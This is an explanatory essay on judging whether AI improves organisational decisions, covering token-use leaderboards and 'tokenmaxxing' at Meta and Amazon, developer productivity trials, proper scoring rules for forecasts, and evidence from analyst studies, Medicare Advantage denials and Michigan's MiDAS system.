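Meta had an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude model. According to People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*, it ranked the 250 heaviest users and awarded badges such as "Token Legend". Employees used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user reached 281 billion. If that user's total covers the same 30 days, it averages more than 100,000 tokens a second, so automated agents must have processed nearly all of them. Meta closed the leaderboard within days of its becoming public. The company described it as a bit of fun and, without mentioning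 gaming, said it was closing it because people had shared its data outside the company.

Amazon's case is better documented. The company wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and early in the year it began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. In May the Financial Times reported that some staff were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building AI agents, to run unnecessary tasks. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* quotes one employee who described "so much pressure to use these tools". Officially, Amazon did not use the numbers in performance reviews, but another employee said managers looked at them anyway, which was apparently enough to make people compete.

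Later that month Amazon closed KiroRank, a leaderboard that a group of employees had built. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." According to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*, a spokesperson said the company had never intended the leaderboard to promote such use. Amazon kept tracking tokens to manage costs and let individual teams measure their own use of AI.

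These reports rest largely on anonymous employees' descriptions of their colleagues, and neither company has published an estimate of how many tokens were wasted. The 31 per cent from the medical-device company is much firmer, but it comes from a different kind of work with a compulsory quota.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in March that he would be "deeply alarmed" if a developer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia has an obvious interest in higher token use, since it makes most of its money from the chips that process tokens. A manager who adopted Huang's view could easily start treating the token bill as productivity itself, an error known as surrogation.

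Attitudes had changed by the autumn, partly because of the cost. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget by the end of April, and its chief operating officer said the company could not connect the extra tokens to better features for customers or more productive developers. There may still have been a benefit that Uber had no good way to measure. An IBM report found that tokenmaxxing had peaked in the spring, according to Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against ‘tokenmaxxing’*.

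Amazon sent its software engineers new guidance in September and published it on 27 October. The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* quotes the guidance as calling token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures of a team. The guidance allows managers to consider these measures with care, and sets no cap on tokens. It also tells engineers that if AI does not help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", which matters because staff who expect blame for not using AI have little reason to report where it fails.

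Amazon says it prefers to judge by long-term outcomes. Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* reports that Marc Brooker, an engineer and vice president in Amazon's cloud business, told CNBC the company looks at "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to live software. This measure is closer to useful work than a token count. But Amazon's teams decide what to launch and how to divide it up, so a team could raise its score by releasing one change in three parts.

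### How much faster developers think they are

Asking staff whether AI helps them would avoid the junk queries, but people can be wrong about this even when they have nothing to gain. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

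The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so its size was quite uncertain. But even the lower end contradicts what the developers believed, even though they had just done the work and nobody's bonus depended on their answers.

The slowdown finding is now out of date because it describes the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that with AI the returning developers took 18 per cent less time and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

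Some developers declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5 per cent of the time on eight of them and 80 per cent on the other two. The true average saving is 20 per cent, but if she keeps the last two out of the trial, METR will measure 5 per cent.

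METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. A re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), is consistent with METR's view. It found a speed-up of 6 per cent across the whole sample, and 12 per cent on the tasks where developers had predicted a large one. So the developers' forecasts may be some guide to which tasks AI would help with, even if they are a poor guide to how much.

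METR believes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, so it has had to use the kind of evidence that its first trial discredited. It still hopes to learn something useful from carefully chosen survey questions combined with records of how people spend their time. None of this evidence would establish whether the developers made better decisions, and some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI.

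Employers who attach rewards to self-reports add a motive to exaggerate. At Ring, Amazon's home-security business, employees seeking promotion must describe, with examples and results, how they have used AI to improve efficiency or customers' experience. Managers must show that they have achieved "more with less" while holding or reducing headcount, as Fortune (2025) reported from an internal email. A candidate who overestimates how much time AI has saved her has no reason to check the figure.

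### What companies tell investors

Self-reports also go from staff to managers and from managers to shareholders. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) used them to measure AI adoption at 13,331 listed companies worldwide, drawing on 340,361 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present their results and answer analysts' questions.

A keyword search picked out sentences about AI, and a language model classified each by whether the company was using or investing in AI or just talking about it. Its labels matched human labels on 87 per cent of 500 test sentences. A company counted as an adopter from the first time it was classified as using or investing in AI in two consecutive quarters, and it kept that status afterwards. By the end of 2025, about 35 per cent of the companies were mentioning their use of AI in a given quarter.

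A company could count as an AI adopter on little evidence. A pilot of a customer-service chatbot was enough, and so was a statement by Hinge Health, an American health company, that it was measuring how many of its engineers used AI tools. An employee's junk queries could therefore add to a usage figure that helps classify the whole company as an adopter.

Rice and Guerrini compared companies that had adopted AI with similar companies that had not. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, adopters' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly and their revenue per employee grew about 1.6 points faster, though the revenue result was only marginally significant. They warn that disclosure is not the same as adoption, and that a company already planning to restructure may choose that moment to start talking about AI. The revenue and employment figures come from company accounts,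 so they are harder to embellish than a remark on a call, but they reflect how well people in the company make decisions only very indirectly.

Executives who lie to investors about AI run a legal risk. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that it fed its clients' data into AI models to choose investments, and the SEC found that it had not. The two firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he had told investors AI was completing customers' purchases when contract workers were doing it by hand.

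Regulators could pursue these claims because it was possible to check whether a system existed and who or what did the work. A statement that AI has "improved decision-making across the business" is much harder to disprove. The threat of prosecution probably does more to deter organisations from inventing AI systems than from exaggerating what real ones achieve.

### What a usage count can establish

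A usage count shows whether people use the AI system at all, which has to be established first because the system cannot have improved the decisions of handlers who never open it. The count also limits how much improvement a company can credit to the system. Suppose an insurer's rate of disputed refusals falls from 8 per cent to 4 per cent and the director credits the AI system, but the log shows that handlers used it on only a tenth of claims. If those claims were typical, preventing every dispute on them would have lowered the overall rate only to 7.2 per cent.

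When staff are under pressure to use AI, a low usage count is more informative than a high one, because they have reason to inflate the count and little reason to hide their use. Some counts are also easier to inflate than others. Tom's Hardware considers the adoption of AI a durable sign of demand, but notes that people can game how heavily they use it. An employee counts once towards the share of staff who use AI in a given week, however many agents she leaves running overnight, although a single trivial query is enough to include her.

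A mandate can also get people to try a tool. At the medical-device company, the share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose from 14.8 to 46 per cent in the first month of the quota. The quota took effect everywhere on the same day, so Gong and colleagues had no comparison group and do not claim to have measured its effect, but so sudden a rise is hard to explain otherwise. About four in ten employees had still not submitted a query by the end of June, despite the threat of fines.

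Usage figures can also help identify where better evidence is worth collecting. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that Amazon's guidance encourages managers to check whether the teams that use AI most are delivering corresponding improvements. The comparison needs care, because those teams may have been the best ones before they had AI. It also needs a measure of improvement that doesn't come from the teams themselves.

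## Forecasts scored against events

An organisation can measure a team's improvement by recording its forecasts and comparing them with outcomes the team doesn't decide. For example, an insurer could ask its claims handlers to state the chance of winning each claim on the day they contest it, and later compare their answers with the courts' rulings. If someone outside the claims department stores the forecasts, the handlers can't revise them after the ruling.

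Recorded forecasts also help to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. A handler who loses a claim she gave an 80 per cent chance of winning may still have judged it well, and probably did if she wins about eight in ten of the claims she rates that way.

### The Brier score

The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the event:

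Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and anyone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some organisations add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects forecasts from a crowd, asked whether regulators would cause OpenAI to stop supporting access in a country it served. The crowd's final forecast was 3 per cent and the event did not happen, so the crowd scored 0.0009. It would have scored 0.94 if the event had happened. Under the resolution rules, which were set in advance, a temporary ban would count but a withdrawal because of sanctions would not. An insurer needs similar rules, or a handler who settles just before trial will be able to argue that she won.

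The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a handler believes that the chance of winning is q and reports p, she should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the second term, which reflects how uncertain the case is. The first term is smallest when she reports what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70 per cent, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70 per cent, 0.25 if she reports 90 per cent and 0.30 if she reports 100 per cent.

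Simpler rules lack this property. If the insurer used the gap between forecast and event without squaring it, the same handler would expect a score of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70 per cent and a better score of 0.30 for reporting 100 per cent, so she would do best to exaggerate every time. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honest reporting a proper scoring rule. Such a rule guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only if the forecaster cares only about her average score, and most ways of gaming forecasts arise when she is pursuing some other reward.

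### Calibration and telling cases apart

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as she says they will, so that about 70 per cent of her 70 per cent forecasts come true. She can easily be calibrated without knowing anything about the individual cases. In an invented example, an insurer wins 60 per cent of its contested claims. Half the claims are strong, with a 90 per cent chance of winning, and half are weak, with a 30 per cent chance. Three handlers forecast the outcomes of the same claims.

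| Handler | Forecast on strong files | Forecast on weak files | Calibration error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the average every time | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| Sorts the files and is calibrated | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.150 |
| Sorts the files but exaggerates | 100% | 10% | 0.025 | 0.175 |

The first handler is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which claims to contest because she lacks discrimination, the statisticians' word for the ability to tell cases apart. Sorting the files correctly takes 0.09 off the score, and the third handler's exaggeration adds 0.025 back. Exaggeration is easier to correct than a lack of discrimination, because a manager who has seen enough of the third handler's forecasts can read her "100 per cent" as 90 and her "10 per cent" as 30.

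A board that looked only at calibration would rank the first handler above the third, and handlers could easily fool it. A handler whose 80 per cent forecasts had come true too rarely could restore her calibration by rating a few near-certain wins at 80 per cent. This would worsen her Brier score, so the board should look at both measures.

AI systems can be miscalibrated in ways a user would struggle to notice. In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 Turbo forecast companies' earnings a year ahead from 7,114 press releases and state its confidence in each forecast. The releases came from the year before and the year after April 2023, when the model's training data ended. Its forecasts were worse for the later releases, but its stated confidence did not systematically fall.

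The same experiment shows why an insurer should be wary of a supplier's back-test, in which an AI system "forecasts" events that have already happened. The model may have learned the outcomes from its training data. Even if it hasn't, it may have learned other things that nobody knew at the time, which Li and colleagues call a "time-traveler's advantage". The insurer can avoid the problem by counting only forecasts recorded before the event.

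### Richer reports and worse forecasts

Stock analysts have worked with something like this system for decades. They forecast companies' earnings per share, a database called I/B/E/S records the forecasts, and the companies later report the actual figures. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) used these records to study what happened after FactSet, a supplier of financial data, added generative AI to its platform in December 2023. The tool, Mercury, answers questions in plain language and draws charts from FactSet's data. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost.

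The study covers 46,853 pairs of a report and a company it discusses, from January 2022 to October 2024. The reports came from 413 analyst teams at 21 brokerages. A language model counted the sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. Xue and colleagues then used difference-in-differences to compare reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not.

Mercury was a success by most visible signs. After its launch, reports that cited FactSet gained 26 per cent more distinct information sources relative to other reports, covered 24 per cent more topics and used 21 per cent more methods. They were also more likely to come out within three days of a company's results.

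The forecasts in them got worse. Xue and colleagues measured accuracy against other analysts who had covered the same company in the previous 90 days:

accuracy = (median error of those analysts − this analyst's error) ÷ standard deviation of those analysts' errors

Suppose the median analyst misses a company's earnings by 10 cents a share and the standard deviation of the errors is 4 cents. An analyst who misses by 8 cents then has a relative accuracy of 0.5. After Mercury arrived, relative accuracy in the FactSet reports fell by 0.157 standard deviations compared with the other reports, or about 0.6 cents a share in this example. That is very little for one forecast, but accuracy fell even though the reports used a quarter more sources.

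The loss was concentrated among analysts with the least attention to spare: those who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. The effect was weak or absent for analysts with lighter loads. Xue and colleagues conclude that AI made information easier to find but left people with more of it to check and reconcile. After the launch, the FactSet reports also contained more conflicting signals about earnings, and forecasts were less accurate when the signals conflicted.

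To test whether the information itself had got worse, they trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, to forecast the same earnings. Its inputs were counts of the positive and negative signals in each report, the company's accounts and the analysts' recent consensus. It forecast slightly better than the analysts on average, and its accuracy did not drop significantly for FactSet reports after the launch, even in the busy groups.

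This supports the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. The random forest could have relied on the accounts and the consensus, in which case worse reports would hardly have affected it. Xue and colleagues partly address this possibility with their finding that the signals in the reports still predicted changes in earnings about as well as before. They also found no sign that analysts lost accuracy by rushing. They acknowledge that the random forest may have benefited from later data, since its training set covered the whole period, and that overload may not be the only cause.

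A bigger weakness is that Xue and colleagues did not observe who used Mercury. They inferred exposure from citations of FactSet, which also sells a lot of data unrelated to AI. They report that FactSet's preview programme for AI products had grown to just over 50 clients by the end of its 2024 financial year, so many of the analysts who cited FactSet may never have opened Mercury. Some analysts in the comparison group were probably using ChatGPT.

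If these mistakes were random, they would make the true effect look smaller. But analysts choose their data supplier report by report, and the share of reports citing FactSet rose from about a quarter to nearly half. If analysts turned to FactSet for the companies they found hardest to forecast, accuracy in those reports would have fallen anyway. This is less likely because the study controls for company, analyst and brokerage, and because reports citing rival suppliers showed no similar change, but Xue and colleagues accept that they can't rule it out.

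The headline estimate has also changed. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) reported 40 per cent more information sources and a 59 per cent rise in forecast errors. The September 2026 version reports 26 per cent more sources and expresses the loss of accuracy in standard deviations, so the two accuracy figures can't be compared directly. The abstract no longer contains the 59 per cent figure. Both versions report a loss of accuracy, and the loss also appears under three other measures.

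### Why other studies disagree

A ban in Italy made it possible to test the effect of losing access to AI. The country's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked from 31 March to 28 April 2023, without warning and over privacy concerns unrelated to finance. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies and still had access. The Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts during the ban, which also reduced forecast accuracy. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing.

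Comparing analysts who cover the same company is a good way to remove the effect of the company's own news, but the numbers are small. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, covered 177 analysts and 112 Italian companies, with about a third of the analysts based in Italy. It found that these analysts became 10.9 per cent less likely to issue any forecast on a company in a given month. This complicates the result on accuracy, because analysts who publish less may also publish on different occasions. Some analysts in Italy could also have got round the ban with software that hides a computer's location.

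Companies' own forecasts also appear to benefit from AI. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Accounting and Management Earnings Forecast*, Li, Ma and colleagues identified adopters by their job advertisements for accountants with AI skills. After adoption, managers forecast their company's earnings more accurately, apparently because new information reached the forecasts sooner and economic uncertainty caused fewer errors. A job advertisement is an even more indirect sign of AI use than a citation of FactSet, and may partly reflect a workforce that is good with technology in general. In *Digital Human Capital and Management Decision-Making*, An, Tian and Xu found that companies with more digital skills forecast more accurately over 2008–2020, mostly before generative AI existed.

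In *AI-powered Analysts*, Kimbrough, Subasi and Liu found that forecasts were more accurate at brokerages that had integrated AI more fully. They attribute this partly to AI reducing the effects of decision fatigue, the decline in people's judgment as they make one decision after another. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the FactSet study, where the analysts who ought to have been most tired did worse with AI.

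Xue and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the Italian one to what the tools do. ChatGPT in early 2023 mainly took over routine work such as summarising, which freed analysts' attention, whereas Mercury supplied more material, which took up their attention. This is plausible, and it would also explain why AI could relieve tired analysts at one brokerage and burden them at another. But it remains a guess, because none of these researchers watched analysts use the tools. Managers forecasting their own company also differ from outside analysts, since AI can help them assemble internal figures they already have a right to see.

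*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives in which the researchers did not have to guess who had used AI. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), participants looked at a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and everyone forecast again.

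The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while participants who talked to colleagues instead lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' forecasts had improved. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. The version they used had no live market data, and it may have encouraged them to assume that a rising price would keep rising.

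Because the executives were randomly assigned, it is fairly safe to conclude that ChatGPT made them more optimistic than discussion did. The conclusion that it made them worse forecasters is much less safe, because all the forecasts were scored against a single event. If Nvidia's shares had climbed steeply that month, the same extra $5.11 would have counted as an improvement. Having three hundred people forecast one price gives a lot of evidence about how people respond to advice, but very little about whether the advice is good. An insurer that tested an AI system on one large court case would have the same problem, however many handlers took part.

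The generative tools in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their effect sizes are a poor guide to current systems. The studies' disagreement is more useful to the insurer, because whether AI improves forecasts seems to depend on what the tool does and how busy its users are. The insurer can check both only in its own records.

### Choosing easy questions

A proper scoring rule stops a forecaster from gaining by misreporting a given case, but it doesn't control which cases she forecasts. Take two hypothetical teams with equal skill and perfect calibration. Some of their questions are easy, and they can honestly answer 95 per cent, for an expected Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. On the rest they can honestly say only 50 per cent, for a score of 0.25. One team fills 80 per cent of its list with easy questions and the other only 20 per cent:

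0.8 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.088

0.2 × 0.0475 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.21

The first team appears to have less than half the error of the second, although the two are equally able. Similarly, if handlers within one team use the AI system mostly for routine claims and forecast the awkward ones themselves, the system's forecasts could score 0.088 and the handlers' own 0.21, even if the system adds nothing. This can happen without anyone intending it, simply because people find the system more convenient for routine work.

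The remedy is to stop forecasters from choosing their own questions. The board could, for example, require a forecast on every contested claim above £10,000 and count a missing forecast as 50 per cent. A skipped question would then score 0.25, and an honest forecast never has a worse expected score. When two teams handle different claims, the board can compare each team with other people who forecast the same claims, as Xue and colleagues compared analysts who covered the same company. A team could still look for questions on which its rivals are weak, so an outsider should also assign the questions.

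### Low forecasts and steered events

Forecasters who are also responsible for the result have a reason to aim low. Listed companies, for example, give investors guidance, a forecast of their own earnings, and look good when they beat it. AI doesn't seem to fix this. Li and colleagues' study of accounting departments found that AI adoption reduced managers' honest errors but not the deliberate bias that came from their economic incentives. A manager with better information can judge more precisely how low to set a forecast so that she can safely beat it.

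A claims director can do the same with costs. Suppose she expects claims to cost £10 million but tells the board £11 million, and they cost £10.1 million. The board congratulates her on saving £900,000. A squared-error score would rate her padded forecast much worse than an honest one, because it missed by £900,000 rather than £100,000. But the score won't change her behaviour if the bonus for beating the forecast is worth more to her than a good score. The board therefore has to stop rewarding her for beating her own forecast and set her target separately.

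It should also check whether the forecasts are more often too high or too low. A director whose honest forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low will beat them about half the time. Her chance of beating at least 18 out of 20 quarterly forecasts is about one in 5,000, if the quarters are independent.

Some forecasters can also change the event. A handler who thinks a claim has a 70 per cent chance of closing this month should expect a score of 0.21 if she reports that honestly. If she reports 100 per cent and then offers the customer an extra £500 to settle, she can score a perfect 0 at the insurer's expense. The most reliable defence is to ask about things the forecaster can't influence, such as whether an independent engineer will find old damage on the car. If the insurer needs to know about closing dates, someone who doesn't handle the claim should forecast them.

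A good forecast can also score badly because someone acted on it. If an AI system gives a customer a 90 per cent chance of suing and a manager phones to put things right, the customer may not sue, and the forecast gets a poor score of 0.81. To avoid this, the insurer can keep some forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, though it then loses the benefit of acting on them.

### Copying and exaggerating

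A cautious forecaster can score respectably by repeating what everyone else says. This is often sensible for the individual, since an average of many forecasts tends to be better than most of the forecasts in it, but it defeats the organisation's purpose in asking several people. In an invented example, ten handlers each forecast repair costs with errors whose standard deviation is 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, the error in their average has a standard deviation of only about 3 per cent. If they copy one another until their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 9 per cent, so the average is little more accurate than a single forecast.

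If all ten handlers ask the same AI system, they will tend to share its mistakes, though they may not think of this as copying. The insurer can collect their forecasts at the same time and keep them sealed until everyone has answered, preferably once before the handlers see the AI system's advice and once after. It can then give credit for improvement on the consensus available at the time, so that a forecaster who repeats the consensus earns zero.

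People who forecast later have more information. In the FactSet study, the average accuracy was 0.435 rather than zero, which suggests that newly revised forecasts were generally better than those from the previous 90 days. An analyst could therefore improve her relative score just by waiting.

Contests with one prize encourage the opposite fault. Suppose 100 forecasters face ten independent questions, and all believe each event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. If everyone reports 70 per cent, they tie, the organiser draws lots, and each has a 1 per cent chance of the prize. If one of them instead reports 100 per cent on every question, she beats the other 99 whenever at least nine of the ten events happen. Her chance of winning rises to about 15 per cent, although her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30.

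Suppliers that compete for a single contract on the strength of a forecasting trial have the same incentive to gamble. With 100 questions, the exaggerator's chance of winning falls to well under one in a thousand, and honesty becomes the better strategy. Paying every forecaster in proportion to her score removes the incentive for anyone who cares only about her average payment. A buyer that can choose only one supplier can't do this, so it needs a trial with many questions.

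### When better forecasts don't change decisions

Even when forecasts improve without any gaming, what the organisation does may not improve. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* describes research in which AI reduced errors in companies' tax forecasts by about 1.1 percentage points. The researchers found no meaningful change in profitability, tax rates or the likelihood that a company would have to correct its published accounts. These outcomes depend on many other things, so a small benefit would be hard to detect, but the better forecasts did not change them dramatically.

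A forecast affects a decision only if it moves somebody across the line between one choice and another. Take again the insurer that can settle a claim for £6,000 or contest it and pay £20,000 if it loses. It should contest when its chance of winning is above 70 per cent. Raising a forecast from 80 to 95 per cent then makes no difference to what the handler does, even if the higher figure is correct. An AI system can even improve the average score while making decisions worse, as in this invented set of 100 claims:

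| Claims | True chance of winning | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | 75% |

If all 100 claims went to court, the expected Brier score would improve from 0.087 to 0.069 with AI. But the handler would now contest the ten weaker claims, which she used to settle. Contesting costs £8,000 a claim on average, £2,000 more than settling, so the insurer loses £20,000 in all. The overall score improves because the system's forecasts are much better on the other 90 claims, where the handler didn't need help, even though they are worse on the ten where the forecast changed her decision.

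The objection is therefore sound, but it applies more to the average score than to forecasting itself. The insurer can also score the choice each forecast implies, using the money at stake. A forecast of 75 per cent means "contest", and its score is whatever contesting costs. A handler still can't expect to score better by reporting anything other than her true belief. This score is cruder because it treats 71 per cent and 99 per cent alike, so the insurer needs more cases to detect a difference. But it would have detected the problem with the ten claims, which the Brier score would have missed.

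Selective labels limit both scores, because no court rules on the ten weaker claims if the handler settles them. The insurer can partly make up for this by adding questions whose answers it will learn whatever the handler decides, such as what the repair will cost. But it gets no verdict on a refusal unless the customer challenges it.

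## Appeals, reversals and complaints

When a customer challenges a refusal, a court, regulator or independent reviewer, rather than the insurer, decides whether to overturn it. But reviewers see only the refusals that customers dispute. If they overturned 30 per cent of disputed refusals before an insurer bought its AI system and 15 per cent afterwards, the claims director would have weaker evidence of better decisions than the fall suggests.

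Complaints also come from outside the insurer, but they are weaker evidence because a complaint may not lead to a ruling, and the insurer can change how many it receives by making it easier or harder to complain.

### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Much of the best evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run health plans for Americans covered by Medicare, the public programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays insurers a set amount per member, so they gain when they spend less on care. Nearly all members need prior authorisation, the insurer's approval in advance, for some services. Some insurers use algorithms in this process.

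The health-policy organisation KFF compiles the figures that insurers report to the government. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the denials, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

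These reversals are less independent of the insurer than they look, because the first appeal goes to the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, the case passes automatically to an independent reviewer only if the insurer upholds its denial. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives overturn rates for 2025 of 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid plans (for people on low incomes) and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The other two kinds of plan have no automatic independent review. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of such a review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine first appeals more closely. If so, a high overturn rate partly reflects a better appeals process.

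The change from 81 per cent in 2024 to 67 per cent in 2025 does not show an improvement, because the 2025 figure covers only the six largest insurers and only non-urgent requests. Insurers also did not have to publish the number of appeals behind their percentages. KFF weighted the 2025 figures by each insurer's membership, which affects the denial rate. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8 per cent, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2 per cent, so both denied about 13 requests per 100 members. If the two had equal membership, their average denial rate would be 8.5 per cent weighted by members and 6.4 per cent weighted by requests.

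### Anywhere from 80 to 980

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 100 patients appeal, and an independent reviewer overturns 80 of those denials, an overturn rate of 80 per cent. If the reviewer is always right, 80 of the appealed denials were wrongful and 20 were justified. The other 900 denials were not appealed, so the insurer could have made anywhere from 80 to 980 wrongful denials with the same overturn rate.

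The same arithmetic applied to Medicare Advantage in 2024 gives a range of about 380,000 to 4.0 million wrongful denials. People who appeal are not a random sample, so it isn't safe to narrow the range by assuming that the remaining denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Some people appeal because a doctor tells them their case is strong, while others with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal.

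The inspector general's figures for care after a hospital stay show how much it matters what share of people appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles these figures, which cover requests to the 19 largest Medicare Advantage organisations in June 2024. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the others.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Denials reversed, as a share of all denials | Highest possible share of wrongful denials |
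|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |

The share of appealed denials that were overturned was far higher for nursing facilities than for other types of care, but insurers reversed a similar share of all denials for each type. Patients may have appealed nursing-facility denials only when they had very strong cases, or those denials may have been worse.

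Even the lower limit of 80 wrongful denials may be too high. KFF points out that a successful appeal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. In that case, the insurer may have decided well both times, given what it knew.

Someone has to review the cases that nobody appealed to find out whether they were decided correctly. HHS OIG (2022) had coding experts and doctors review a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. It estimated that 13 per cent of denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. That year patients appealed against 7.5 per cent of denials and won more than eight in ten appeals. Based on the appeals alone, the share of wrongful denials could have been anything from about 6 to about 99 per cent. Applying the overturn rate to all denials would have overstated the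 share about sixfold.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. If its records conflicted, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was up to four times the amount in question. Many people learned of the finding only when the state seized their wages or tax refunds.

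After claimants sued, the agency reviewed about 62,800 fraud findings. It concluded that 85 per cent of the roughly 40,200 findings that MiDAS had made alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Someone cleared of fraud could still have been overpaid by mistake. People can't appeal against a decision they don't know about, so the number of successful appeals would have been a very poor guide to MiDAS's accuracy.

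### What investigators found about the algorithms

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the fullest official account of how Medicare Advantage insurers used automation. It draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was introducing several kinds of automation. The company's overall denial rate, the only one the public could see, barely changed between 2019 and 2022.

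The company denied 1.4 per cent of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6 per cent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth, a sister company with an algorithm called nH Predict, managed these requests.

This timing doesn't establish that the algorithms caused the denials. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make decisions about admission to facilities, and the staff concluded that the figures were troubling whether software or people were responsible. According to the minutes of one internal meeting, early tests of an automated authorisation model had produced faster reviews and more denials, and the extra denials were due to evidence that the first review had missed. The rise in denials doesn't show whether that explanation is right and the model improved decisions, or wrong and the model harmed patients.

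In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023, families allege that UnitedHealthcare used the nH Predict algorithm to override doctors, and that the algorithm has an error rate of 90 per cent. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The 90 per cent figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, so even if it is accurate, it covers only people who appealed, and the plaintiffs say that hardly anyone appeals.

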